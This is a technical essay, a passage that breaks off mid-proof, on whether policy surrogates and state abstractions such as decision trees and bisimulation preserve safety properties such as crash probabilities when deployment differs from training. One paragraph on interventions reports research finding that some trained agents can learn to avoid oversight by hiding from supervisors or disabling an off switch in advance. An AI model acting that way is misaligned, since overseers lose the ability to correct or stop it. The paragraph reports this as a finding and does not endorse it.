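# Which Policy Abstractions Preserve Safety-Relevant Behavior off the Training Distribution

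## What is a policy abstraction, and what should it preserve?

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every situation it can meet. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the policy is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to tell from them what the agent will do. People often study a simpler object instead, such as a decision tree, an automaton (a machine with a short list of internal states and rules for moving between them), a small model over grouped situations, or a reduced neural network. The simpler object is called a policy abstraction, or surrogate, and the network it stands in for is the original policy. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from policies with continuous actions, has the typical aim of learning a small surrogate whose actions are close to those of a deep network. Of the 88 works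 on interpretable policies in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 34 build surrogates and the other 54 train policies that people can understand from the start. Decision trees are the most common form.

People normally fit and test a surrogate on states that the original policy visited, but harm often happens in other states. An overseer who relies on the surrogate in those states needs some reason to think that it still matches the original, at least in the respects that matter for safety. What counts as a good enough reason depends on what the surrogate is for, which behavior it must preserve, and what has changed since training.

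### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Abel's example is a small grid world with eleven open cells and four moves. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Entering the top right cell gives a reward of 1, entering the cell just below it gives −1, and entering either one ends the episode.

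A policy π for this world assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every cell, including cells the agent never enters. The agent's goal is a high sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. At Abel's γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now. The value function V gives the expected discounted sum from a state when the agent follows π. The action-value function Q gives the same expectation when the agent takes some chosen action first and follows π afterwards:

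$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

For instance, stepping right from the cell to the left of the penalty has a Q-value of −1 under every policy, because that step ends the episode. A star marks the best achievable versions, as in π*, V* and Q*.

How often a policy enters each state is its visitation distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives the discounted form,

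$$d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s)\Bigr],$$

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. An agent that has learned to walk up the left wall of the grid and along the top row concentrates its visits on those few cells. Elsewhere d is at or near zero, although π still prescribes an action there.

A state abstraction φ maps each original state to an abstract state, and so sorts the original states into groups. Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's side-to-side position doesn't affect the best action, so φ can keep only the position along the hallway, which reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states. To follow a policy over groups in the original environment, the agent observes s, computes φ(s), and takes the action for that group. A decision tree implicitly contains such a map, since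 all states that end in the same leaf get the same action. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five kinds of φ, from those that preserve the environment's one-step behavior to those that preserve only the best action.

Turning the groups into a small MDP also requires choosing how much each original state counts within its group. Abel's construction sets this with a weighting function, and the group's transition probabilities are the weighted averages of its members'. If the weights come from training visits, a state with 1% of its group's visits gets 1% of the weight in the group's predicted behavior. Two small models with the same φ can therefore give different crash probabilities if they use different weights.

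### Prediction, evidence and deployment

A surrogate can be used to predict what the original network will do in a given state. The usual measure of this is fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) defines as the percentage of states in which surrogate and original output the same action. Because fidelity is an average over the sampled states, rare states barely affect it. *ORCAID* separates fidelity from performance, which is how well the surrogate itself solves the task. Even in Abel's grid, a surrogate can match the original's performance without matching its actions. One shortest route to the goal goes up the left wall and along the top, and another goes along the bottom, right beside the penalty cell. A surrogate that takes the bottom route performs exactly as well as an original that takes the top one, but it mispredicts the original's actions from the first move.

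The other two uses involve proof. When the network is too hard to verify, someone verifies the surrogate instead, then either treats the result as evidence about the network or deploys the surrogate in the network's place. Without further argument, the proof applies to the deployed system only if that system is the surrogate, and even then the proof has to model the environment correctly.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how much depends on the further argument from the abstraction to the original policy. Their original policies are networks that steer a team of drones, five in the main experiment, over a 20 × 20 grid to capture three targets while exchanging messages. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's network, using 100,000 state-action pairs, and measured 97.9% fidelity on 20,000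 held-out pairs. They then translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that computes the probability that a run meets a stated condition. For the trees, PRISM computed a collision probability of 0.3%, against a limit of 1%.

That figure is for the trees. Farooq and Iqbal write that they verify an abstraction, "not neural policies directly", and they derive a bound to connect the two. If tree and network disagree in a share ε of states and an episode lasts H steps, the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus H·ε. The reasoning is that both produce the same run until they first disagree, which could happen at any of the H steps. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the added term is 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. They therefore ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions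 in 0.2% of them. The claim about the networks is based on this simulation, which did not need the trees. The trees make the policy easier to inspect, because an auditor can trace the paths to collision-prone leaves and read a subtree of 8 to 15 nodes.

If the decision trees flew the drones directly, the argument would need fewer steps. The PRISM model would still not exactly match the drones' behavior, because it gives each leaf a small chance of a random action and uses estimates of the neighbors' behavior from 1,000 recorded episodes. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that these approximations overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

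A surrogate can be tied more closely to the original when the inputs are few enough to list. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studies circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out one narrow task, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. When a circuit is too hard to encode for an automatic solver, Somani checks a surrogate against it on every input in a declared finite domain, then checks a short symbolic program against the surrogate on the same inputs. If both checks pass, the program describes the circuit's decisions exactly on that domain, but the checks establish nothing about inputs outside it. For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani took the deployment route instead. He built a symbolic program into the network, adjusted the result, and verified it on 1,280 prompts. He describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact,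 not the unmodified model".

### Which behavior matters for safety

A surrogate that matched the policy's action in every state would preserve all of its behavior, but surrogates rarely achieve this and overseers rarely need it. A narrower requirement starts with preserving state labels. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) add to the MDP a function that labels states, for example as failures, and require that φ never group states with different labels. If a surrogate merges a safe state with an unsafe one, an overseer cannot use the surrogate's states to ask whether the policy is safe.

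Sometimes the behavior of interest is just the action taken in specified states. For example, a drone must not move into an adjacent cell that another drone occupies. To support this check, the surrogate only needs to match the original policy in those states, and the check doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is harder to preserve. Delgrange and colleagues define it as the probability that a run ever enters a labelled set of states, with a variant in which the run must reach a safe destination without first passing through a failure. It depends on the actions throughout the run and on how the environment responds to them. One disagreement between the abstraction and the original policy can therefore decide whether a danger arises ten steps later, while a thousand disagreements in harmless states may change nothing. In the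 drone experiment, 68% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred in crowded regions, with at least three neighbors in communication range, but only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. Farooq and Iqbal use this to explain why the collision probabilities of trees and networks differ by just 0.1 percentage points, while the probabilities of capturing all three targets differ by 4.4. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on where the disagreements happened to occur.

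An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of every run. Formally, it is the complement of reaching a violation, and unlike in the previous case, the permitted probability is zero. A single reachable state in which the original breaks the condition refutes the invariant, however accurate the surrogate is elsewhere. Many properties that use the word "always" are weaker. Farooq and Iqbal require the drones to keep a minimum separation throughout an episode with probability at least 95%, and the trees reach 97.2%. This requirement limits a reachability probability to 5% rather than zero, so it is not an invariant.

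Overseers also care about what a policy does after someone intervenes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model intervention by adding to the MDP a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the state. The executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, as when a supervisor takes the wheel. They show that the agent's response depends on the training method. Q-learning, which estimates Q* from experience, converges under the usual conditions to a policy that ignores the interventions. Methods that search directly for high total reward can favor policies that avoid them, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. Two networks could behave identically in every undisturbed run but differently once a supervisor steps in, and a surrogate fitted to undisturbed runs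 would have no data to distinguish them.

Interventions are also not spread evenly across states. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that humans overseeing robots focus on the moments before an irreversible contact and on states on which the policy was never trained. A surrogate has the least data in these situations.

### What "off the training distribution" can mean

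In the mildest case, the policy, environment and starting states are the same as in training, and the state is simply rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To be confident by random testing that a failure rate is below some ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes, so an evaluation of ordinary size would probably have included no falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier, clumsier versions of the agent and used it to choose risky starting positions. They then needed a median of 33 episodes to produce a fall. More data, or better chosen data, can in principle overcome this kind of rarity.

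If the starting states or the acting policy change, however, states that were rare or absent may become common. Farooq and Iqbal limit their guarantees to drones placed uniformly at random and say they do not cover clustered starts. They note that a user can rerun the verification with another starting distribution without fitting new trees. The new result would apply to the trees, but the 97.9% fidelity and the simulation of the networks both come from the old starts. Someone would have to repeat both measurements from the new starts before the result could count as evidence about the networks.

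Deploying a surrogate changes which policy is acting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how errors can then compound when a policy imitates an expert. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it would make about Tε errors over T steps if it stayed in those states. But its first error can lead to states the expert never saw, where it has learned nothing, so the expected number of errors can grow as large as T²ε. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the imitator would average one error per run in the expert's states, but in the worst case it would err at nearly every step. A human takeover has a similar effect on the original policy, which regains control in a state it might not have reached by itself.

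Finally, the dynamics (the transition probabilities) may change, for example through different friction or gravity (*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, 2022). Like new starting states, new dynamics can expose an agent to different regions of the state space (*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They also change what an action does in a state the agent knows well. Even a surrogate that copied the original perfectly in every state would then be of limited use to a verifier, because any crash probability computed from the old transitions would be out of date for both, although the surrogate would still predict the original's actions. And if φ grouped states because they used to respond to actions in the same way, they may no longer do so.

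### A robot on three floors

We can compare abstractions by hand in a small example. A robot encounters a floor of type A, B or C and chooses to go or stop.

| Floor | Share of training data | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | reaches the goal, reward 1 | ends safely, reward 0 |
| B | 1% | probability 0.9: reaches the goal, reward 1; probability 0.1: crashes, reward 0 | ends safely, reward 0 |
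| C | 1% | reaches the goal, reward 0.9 | ends safely, reward 0 |

All end states are absorbing, so the robot stays there and receives no further reward. Each episode contains a single decision, so discounting has no effect. Only the crash state is labeled "unsafe". In 1,000 training episodes the robot meets floor B about ten times, and if it always goes, about one of those ten episodes ends in a crash. Moving the robot to a building where half the floors are of type B would change the starting distribution and leave the rest of the table unchanged. A spill that raised the crash probability on B from 0.1 to 0.3 would change the dynamics.

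## What does each level of the state-abstraction hierarchy preserve?

Whether the robot's three floors belong in one group depends on what the grouping must preserve. If an overseer only needs to know the best action, one group is enough, since going is best on every floor. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted earlier researchers' grouping rules into five levels, from finest to coarsest, in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. Each level sets a condition that two states must meet before φ may group them. In the table, g is any group and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. Conditions that mention an action a must hold for every action.

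| Level | Condition on two states in one group | What the grouping keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | $R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)$ and $\sum_{s'\in g}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in g}T(s'\mid s_2,a)$ | the reward of each action and its chance of leading to each group |
| Qπ-irrelevance | $Q^{\pi}(s_1,a)=Q^{\pi}(s_2,a)$ for every policy π | the long-run value of each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
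| Q*-irrelevance | $Q^{*}(s_1,a)=Q^{*}(s_2,a)$ | the long-run value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| a*-irrelevance | $\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s_1,a)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s_2,a)$ and $V^{*}(s_1)=V^{*}(s_2)$ | the best action and its value |
| π*-irrelevance | $\pi^{*}(s_1)=\pi^{*}(s_2)$ for some optimal policy π* | the best action |

Li and colleagues proved that a grouping that meets one row's condition also meets the conditions of all the rows below it. For example, if two states have the same optimal value for every action, they also have the same best action and the same value for that action, so Q*-irrelevance implies a*-irrelevance. Dropping the requirement that the best action's value be the same gives π*-irrelevance. None of the implications holds in reverse, so a coarser level may merge states that a finer level has to keep apart.

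The step from model-irrelevance to Qπ-irrelevance needs a restriction that Abel's version lacks, since it lets π be any policy. Suppose two identical hallways lead to identical floors, hallway 1 to floor 1 and hallway 2 to floor 2, and a policy goes on floor 1 but stops on floor 2. Model-irrelevance allows the two hallways to be grouped together, and likewise the two floors, but under this policy hallway 1 is worth more than hallway 2. The ordering holds if π must act the same way in all the states in a group. A trained network may not do this, so an overseer has to check that it does before relying on the ordering.

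### Planning and learning with groups

Li and colleagues also asked whether an agent that sees only groups of states can still act optimally in the original environment. In planning, the agent computes the best policy for the small MDP, which has averaged rewards and transitions. That policy is also optimal in the original MDP for every level except π*-irrelevance, where it can be worse.

Q-learning needs no model. Walsh and colleagues write its update for groups as

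$$Q(\phi(s_t),a_t)\;\xleftarrow{\;\alpha_t\;}\;r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a'),$$

which moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the quantity on the right. With model-, Qπ- or Q*-irrelevance, the estimates converge and yield an optimal policy. With a*-irrelevance they may never settle, although they do converge if the agent's behavior stays fixed during learning, and in both cases the action with the highest estimate is optimal. With π*-irrelevance they can converge to estimates that recommend a bad policy.

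Under a*-irrelevance, states in the same group can have different values for their non-optimal actions. Suppose the best action is worth 1 in both states of a group, but another action is worth 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. The group's estimate for that other action drifts between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on which state the agent has visited more often lately. The agent still picks the best action, because even 0.6 is less than 1. Under π*-irrelevance, even the best action can have different values within a group, and averaging those values can change which action looks best in other states.

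Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a counterexample with four states, each described by two variables, X and Y, and two actions, drawn as solid and dashed arrows. The agent starts in a state with X = 0. The solid action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state with X = 1, where either action gives 3 and ends the episode. The dashed action gives 1 and leads to a poor state, also with X = 1, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The agent can get the highest total reward, 3, without looking at Y by taking solid at X = 0 and dashed at X = 1. Y is therefore irrelevant to the optimal policy, and π*-irrelevance allows the agent to merge the rich and poor states.

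Suppose the agent merges them, with weight w on the rich state. In the merged state, dashed is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, which is at least as good as solid at 3w. At X = 0 both actions now seem to lead to the same state, so solid looks worth 1 + 2w and dashed looks worth 2 + 2w. Dashed looks better by 1 for every w, so the agent chooses it and collects 2 instead of 3. More data would not help, since it can only change w.

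The same example shows how a merged model can be accurate for the policy that produced the data and wrong for any other. If an optimal agent gathers the data, it never visits the poor state, so w = 1. The merged model then correctly predicts a return of 3 for the optimal policy, but it predicts 4 for starting with dashed, when the true return is at most 2.

Abel lists the value loss of π*-irrelevance as zero. This is consistent with these results because some optimal policy treats all the states in each group alike, so the groups can represent it, but trying to find that policy from the merged model can fail. This failure need not concern an overseer who already has a policy and only wants to describe its actions. It does matter if they use the merged transitions to compute a return or a crash probability.

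Jong and Stone looked for irrelevant variables in a small simulated taxi task with 500 states, in which a passenger's destination matters only after the taxi has picked the passenger up. They trained 25 agents, tested each variable in the states along 20 sample runs, and fitted rules to extend the results to the other states. The rules correctly captured when the destination matters. But they also got a rule, consistent with the tested states, under which the taxi's vertical position is irrelevant whenever it carries a passenger in the rightmost column. The best move there is usually to drive left, but the rule fails when the passenger wants to go to the landmark in the upper right corner.

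They guarded against such errors by using each grouping only inside an option, a temporary mode of behavior that the agent can choose or decline and that has a 1% chance of ending at each step. On larger maps with random obstacles, agents with these options learned an optimal policy much faster than agents without them. The safeguard works because a bad grouping lowers the agent's reward and the agent learns to avoid that option, whereas an overseer who reads a surrogate gets no such feedback.

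Jong and Stone also note that variables that are each irrelevant on their own may not be irrelevant together. For example, if a robot has two copies of the same sensor reading, a policy can ignore either copy but may not be able to ignore both. Someone who simplifies a policy's inputs by testing them one at a time could therefore discard information the policy needs.

### Transfer to new environments

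Walsh and colleagues used the hierarchy to decide which features an agent can ignore in new environments. Their algorithm samples a set of source MDPs, solves them, and applies one level of the hierarchy to each. In target MDPs from the same distribution, it then keeps every feature that mattered in at least one source MDP and drops the rest.

The example is a grid world in which each state has four features: the coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the Counter, for a fixed penalty of 1, or raise the Color, for a penalty of one more than the current Color. Color and Counter each have d possible values, and d differs between environments.

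| Level | Features kept | Growth of the abstract state space with d | Best policy found in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*-irrelevance | Color, Y, X | proportional to d | optimal |
| a*-irrelevance | Y, X | constant | optimal |
| π*-irrelevance | X | constant | suboptimal |

All three levels drop Counter because it doesn't affect any action's value. Q*-irrelevance must keep Color because the penalty for raising Color depends on its current value. An optimal agent has no reason to raise Color, so a*-irrelevance can drop it too. π*-irrelevance compresses the state the most, leaving only X, but planning with X alone fails in the targets.

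This is the same planning failure as in Jong and Stone's example. It would also occur in the source environments, so it is weak evidence about what happens when environments change. Walsh and colleagues address change more directly when they note that their guarantees for the finer levels assume a large number of source MDPs. With few sources, or an unusual target, they say the selected features may not be enough to find the optimal policy. A feature that matters only in rare environments may be missing from every source.

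The remaining features also limit what an overseer can learn. With X and Y alone, the overseer can determine what the best agent does and how much reward it receives. But if a flawed network raises the Color anyway, the penalty each time is 1 when Color is 0 and 10 when Color is 9, and a model without Color cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The three floors under π* and Q*

Suppose the robot follows the optimal policy and always goes. π*-irrelevance allows A, B and C to form a single cell. A surrogate with the rule "go" for that cell matches the policy on 100% of floors, whatever the building's mix of A, B and C.

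The merged cell's crash probability is an average weighted by the training shares: 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.001. This is correct for the building where the robot trained. If every floor becomes B, the true probability rises to 0.1, but the merged model still gives 0.001.

Q*-irrelevance does somewhat better. Going is worth 1 on A and 0.9 on both B and C, while stopping is worth 0 everywhere. A must therefore stay separate, but B and C may share a cell. B and C appeared equally often in the training data, so the model assigns their cell a crash probability of 0.05, although the true probabilities are 0.1 for B and 0 for C.

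| Floors in deployment | True crash rate | Rate from the π* grouping | Rate from the Q* grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| half A, half B | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| all B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| all C | 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

With the Q* grouping, the estimate for B is off by a factor of only two because B and C make up equal shares of the training data. If B had made up 0.01% of the data and C 1.99%, the shared cell would have a crash probability of 0.0005, and the estimate for B would be too low by a factor of 200.

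Floors B and C share a cell because a value combines good and bad outcomes into a single number. A 90% chance of earning 1 on B has the same value as a certain 0.9 on C. A penalty for crashing would separate these two floors but would not solve the problem in general. With a penalty of 1, going on B would be worth 0.8, and B could then share a cell with another floor that gives a reward of 0.8 with no risk of crashing.

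A finer level of the hierarchy doesn't separate B from C either. The goal state and the crash state are both absorbing and give no further reward, so even model-irrelevance allows them to be grouped together. B and C then have the same expected reward and the same transitions between groups. A safety label on the crash state would prevent this grouping.

### Levels for a given policy

Li and colleagues designed their hierarchy to help agents learn and plan, so its three coarser levels refer to what an optimal agent would do or earn, but an overseer studies a particular network, which may be flawed. Suppose the robot's network goes on floors A and B but stops on floor C. π*-irrelevance still allows a single cell for all three floors, because going is optimal on each. No rule for that cell can describe what the network does on all three, and a surrogate that always goes would mispredict the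 network every time the robot is on floor C.

*Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (Hao, Su and colleagues, 2024) restates the levels for a fixed policy π. It aims to estimate how much reward π would earn, using data collected by another policy b. In this version, π-irrelevance requires grouped states to have the same action probabilities under π, and Qπ-irrelevance requires them to have equal action values under π. Li and colleagues use the second name differently, for equal action values under every policy.

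For a fixed policy, part of the ordering no longer holds, because a grouping can preserve all the policy's action values without preserving its actions. States with equal action values have the same best action, which an optimal agent takes but a flawed agent may not. For the network that stops on C, the action values on B and C are equal, at 0.9 for going and 0 for stopping, yet the network acts differently on the two floors. An overseer who needs a grouping to preserve both action values and actions therefore has to require each separately.

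Hao and colleagues add a condition that takes account of how visits change. For each state and action, they divide the discounted share of visits under π, which is $d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, by μ(s, a), the long-run share in the data:

$$w^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

A grouping is wπ-irrelevant if all the states in each group have the same ratio for each action. The definition uses the ratio for a change of policy, but the same arithmetic works for a change of starting states. If the always-going robot moves to a building where every floor is B, the ratio is 100 for going on B and 0 for going on A or C. The condition then keeps B in its own group. But to use this condition, an overseer must know in advance how often each floor will occur in deployment.

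One motive for grouping states in this setting is that two policies can take different paths through the original states but similar paths through the groups, which reduces the gap between the data and the policy under study. This can help in estimating a return, but it can also remove the warning signs of a safety problem. When A, B and C form one group, the robot spends all its time in that group before and after the move, so the visitation distribution over groups doesn't change even though the crash rate rises a hundredfold.

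Hao and colleagues also point out that the grouped data may no longer come from an MDP. In Jong and Stone's example, the merged state yields 3 if the agent arrived by the solid action and at most 1 if it arrived by the dashed one, so what happens next depends on the agent's history as well as its current group. Many methods for computing values or reachability probabilities assume this cannot happen. Model-irrelevance rules it out, because the current group and the action determine the probabilities of the next group.

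*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines Zπ-irrelevance, which groups state-action pairs that have the same distribution of returns under π, not just the same expected return. To make this condition usable, the paper divides the range of returns into K equal bins and groups pairs whose returns fall in each bin with the same probability. The groups then determine Qπ to within the range divided by K.

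On the robot's floors, this is an improvement because Zπ-irrelevance separates going on floor B from going on floor C whenever K is at least 2. Going on B returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, while going on C always returns 0.9. But Zπ-irrelevance still depends only on returns. If there were a fourth floor where going always crashed, the return would always be 0, the same as for stopping safely on floor A, so Zπ-irrelevance might group a guaranteed crash with a safe stop.

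### Grouping policies instead of states

The groupings so far are of states, but *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) groups policies. It uses "policy abstraction" to mean this grouping, not a surrogate for a single policy. The paper examines when two policies count as the same, which an overseer must also decide before saying that a surrogate matches the original.

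Two policies can be equivalent in three main ways. They are equivalent in distribution if they have the same action probabilities in every state. They are equivalent in influence if they produce the same next-state probabilities from every state. They are equivalent in value if their value functions Vπ are the same in every state. Equivalence in distribution implies equivalence in influence, because the same actions have the same effects. Equivalence in influence implies equivalence in value only if rewards depend on states alone. If two actions lead to the same next state but give different rewards, two policies can be equivalent in influence and still have different values.

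If two policies have the same influence, meaning the same next-state probabilities in every state, they generate the same distribution over sequences of states. They are therefore equally likely to enter an unsafe state from any starting state. Policies with equal value can visit different states, so their chances of entering an unsafe one can differ. In Abel's grid, the top route and the bottom route earn the same return, but the bottom route passes beside the penalty cell. If moves sometimes slipped sideways, an agent on that route could end up in the penalty cell.

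Neural networks are rarely exactly equivalent, so Zhang and colleagues turn each type of equivalence into a distance. They compare the two policies' action probabilities, next-state probabilities or returns in each state and average the differences over a chosen distribution of states. Fidelity is closely related to the distance between action probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues computed the value, action and influence distances between pairs of policies in three 5 × 5 grid worlds, with increasing randomness in the environment. In a world where two different routes lead to the same goal, the value distance does not reflect the difference between the routes. In a world with a doorway, the action distance can miss differences in the policies' consequences, and it stays the same however random the environment becomes. They note that giving more weight to key states could fix this, but the action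 probabilities alone don't reveal which states those are. Only the influence distance distinguished the policies in every world and at every level of randomness. Three small grids are limited evidence, but the weakness of the action distance follows from its definition, which includes no information about consequences.

Value does better when the task is to predict returns. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues learned compact descriptions of policies and used them to predict the returns of policies outside the training set. When they trained on a random 20% of the policies for a simulated lunar lander, descriptions based on actions, influence and value all had errors of about 0.0015. When they trained on the worst-performing 20% and tested on the better ones, the errors rose to 0.137 for actions, 0.091 for influence and 0.047 for value. A test on policies similar to the training set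 would not have revealed this difference. Value's advantage makes sense because the experiment tested only predictions of returns, and an overseer can learn little from it about predicting crashes.

Two policies that choose the same actions in every state remain equivalent when the dynamics change, but two that are equivalent only in influence may not. On a dry floor, a policy that brakes hard and one that brakes gently may both stop a robot in the same cell, which makes them equivalent in influence. On a wet floor, they may stop it in different cells, one of which may be unsafe.

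## When does bisimulation preserve safety properties?

Model-irrelevance, the finest level of the hierarchy, is the same condition as bisimulation, which computer scientists use to decide whether two machines behave alike. Larsen and Skou developed a version for systems with random transitions in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing* (1989). The usual definition for MDPs, from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), requires any two states in the same group to have, for every action, the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

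An overseer can also require that the two states have the same labels. Delgrange and colleagues' definition lets the user choose whether to compare rewards, labels or both, and this choice determines which safety questions an overseer can answer using the grouping.

The condition on transitions refers to the groups themselves, so nobody can check a pair of states in isolation. Putting every state in its own group always satisfies the definition but simplifies nothing. The useful grouping merges as many states as the conditions permit, and two states are bisimilar if it puts them in the same group.

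*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) uses the dice game craps as an example. A player whose first roll is 4 or 10 wins by rolling the same number again before a 7. Two dice have a 3 in 36 chance of totaling 4 and the same chance of totaling 10. A player who needs a 4 and a player who needs a 10 therefore have equal chances of winning, losing and having to roll again, so their states are bisimilar.

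### Splitting groups until they are stable

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds the largest bisimulation by repeatedly splitting groups of states. The user chooses the initial groups, for instance by reward. The algorithm then takes a group, an action and a target group, and computes each member's probability of moving into the target under that action. If the probabilities differ, it splits the group so that members with equal probabilities stay together. Splitting one group can mean that others need splitting too, so the algorithm repeats the check until none do.

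The refinement algorithm never has to undo a split. The final groups subdivide the current ones, so two states with equal chances of reaching every final group also have equal chances of reaching every current group. If two states' chances differ now, they must therefore end up in different final groups. This is why the result doesn't depend on the order of the splits. The number of splits is at most the number of final groups, and the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of final groups.

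Dean and Givan's example has three yes-or-no variables, which give eight states. The reward depends only on the first variable, and the second affects whether the first will be true at the next step. The algorithm sorts the states into three groups, those where the first variable is true, those where the second is true but the first is false, and those where both are false. The third variable drops out because it affects neither the other variables nor the reward. If it recorded whether a guard rail was in place, the reduced model would omit that information unless the user had separated states with the rail from states without it in the initial partition.

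The algorithm can be slow when logical formulas describe the groups, because finding the coarsest grouping is then NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all cases. Dean and Givan show that a faster method may split more than necessary and still give an exact model, though with more groups. Merging too much, however, makes the model inexact. Where the full computation is feasible, it can make verification much faster. Katoen reports that a model of a wireless communication protocol shrank from 3.1 million states to about 136,000 groups, which made verification six times faster, even including the time for grouping. Mohagheghi and Salehi, in *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, speed up the splitting by choosing the order of target groups and storing intermediate results in hash tables.

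### The three floors with and without a safety label

The robot's world has six states: floors A, B and C, and the end states goal, crash and stopped. Going has an expected reward of 1 on A and 0.9 on both B and C. Stopping always gives 0, and so does any action in an end state.

If the overseer compares only rewards, the initial partition is {A}, {B, C} and {goal, crash, stopped}. Every action in every state leads to the third group with probability 1, so all the groups are stable and the algorithm finishes without splitting any of them.

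The small model predicts every return correctly, but it has no crash state, so the overseer can't use it to ask how likely a crash is. The π* and Q* groupings at least gave a crash probability, although it was wrong. Adding the fourth floor, where going always crashes, makes the problem worse. Both of its actions give a reward of 0 and lead to states that give 0 forever, so this floor is bisimilar to the goal.

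If the overseer also marks the crash state "unsafe", the initial partition becomes {A}, {B, C}, {goal, stopped} and {crash}. When the algorithm checks {B, C} against {crash} for the action "go", it finds that B leads to the crash state with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0, so it separates B and C. No further split is necessary.

An overseer who cares only about crashes can use the label and ignore rewards. The first partition then has two groups, the crash state and everything else. B is the only other state that can move into the crash state, so the algorithm splits B off and stops.

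| What the initial partition compares | Final groups | Crash probability of going on B |
|---|---|---|
| rewards | {A}, {B, C}, {goal, crash, stopped} | the model has no crash state |
| rewards and the "unsafe" label | {A}, {B}, {C}, {goal, stopped}, {crash} | 0.1 |
| the "unsafe" label | {A, C, goal, stopped}, {B}, {crash} | 0.1 |

The label-only model is as small as the reward-only model and gives the correct crash probability for every floor. The overseer can't use it to check whether the robot reaches its goal, because the goal and stopped states share a group. Even the five-group model merges these states, so checking task completion would require a "goal" label.

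Respecting labels is necessary but not enough. The grouping {A, B, C}, {goal, stopped}, {crash} keeps safe and unsafe states apart, but it is not a bisimulation because the floors it groups together have different chances of leading to a crash. The label must be in place before splitting starts so that the algorithm can trace the distinction back to the states that can lead to a crash.

### What bisimilar states have in common

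The safety questions so far concern single steps, but most real ones concern whole runs. Verifiers often write these questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas combine labels with limits on the probability of future events. A formula might require that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, or that the robot has at least a 95% probability of reaching its goal without passing through an unsafe state.

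Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of transition probabilities. Katoen states the central theorem for such chains: when bisimulation compares labels, two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Bisimilar states therefore have the same probability of ever reaching the unsafe set.

The proof for reachability is short. Let F be the unsafe set and P(s, g) the probability of moving from s into group g in one step. Among states outside F from which a run can reach F, the reachability probabilities x are the only solution of

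$$x_s=P(s,F)+\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

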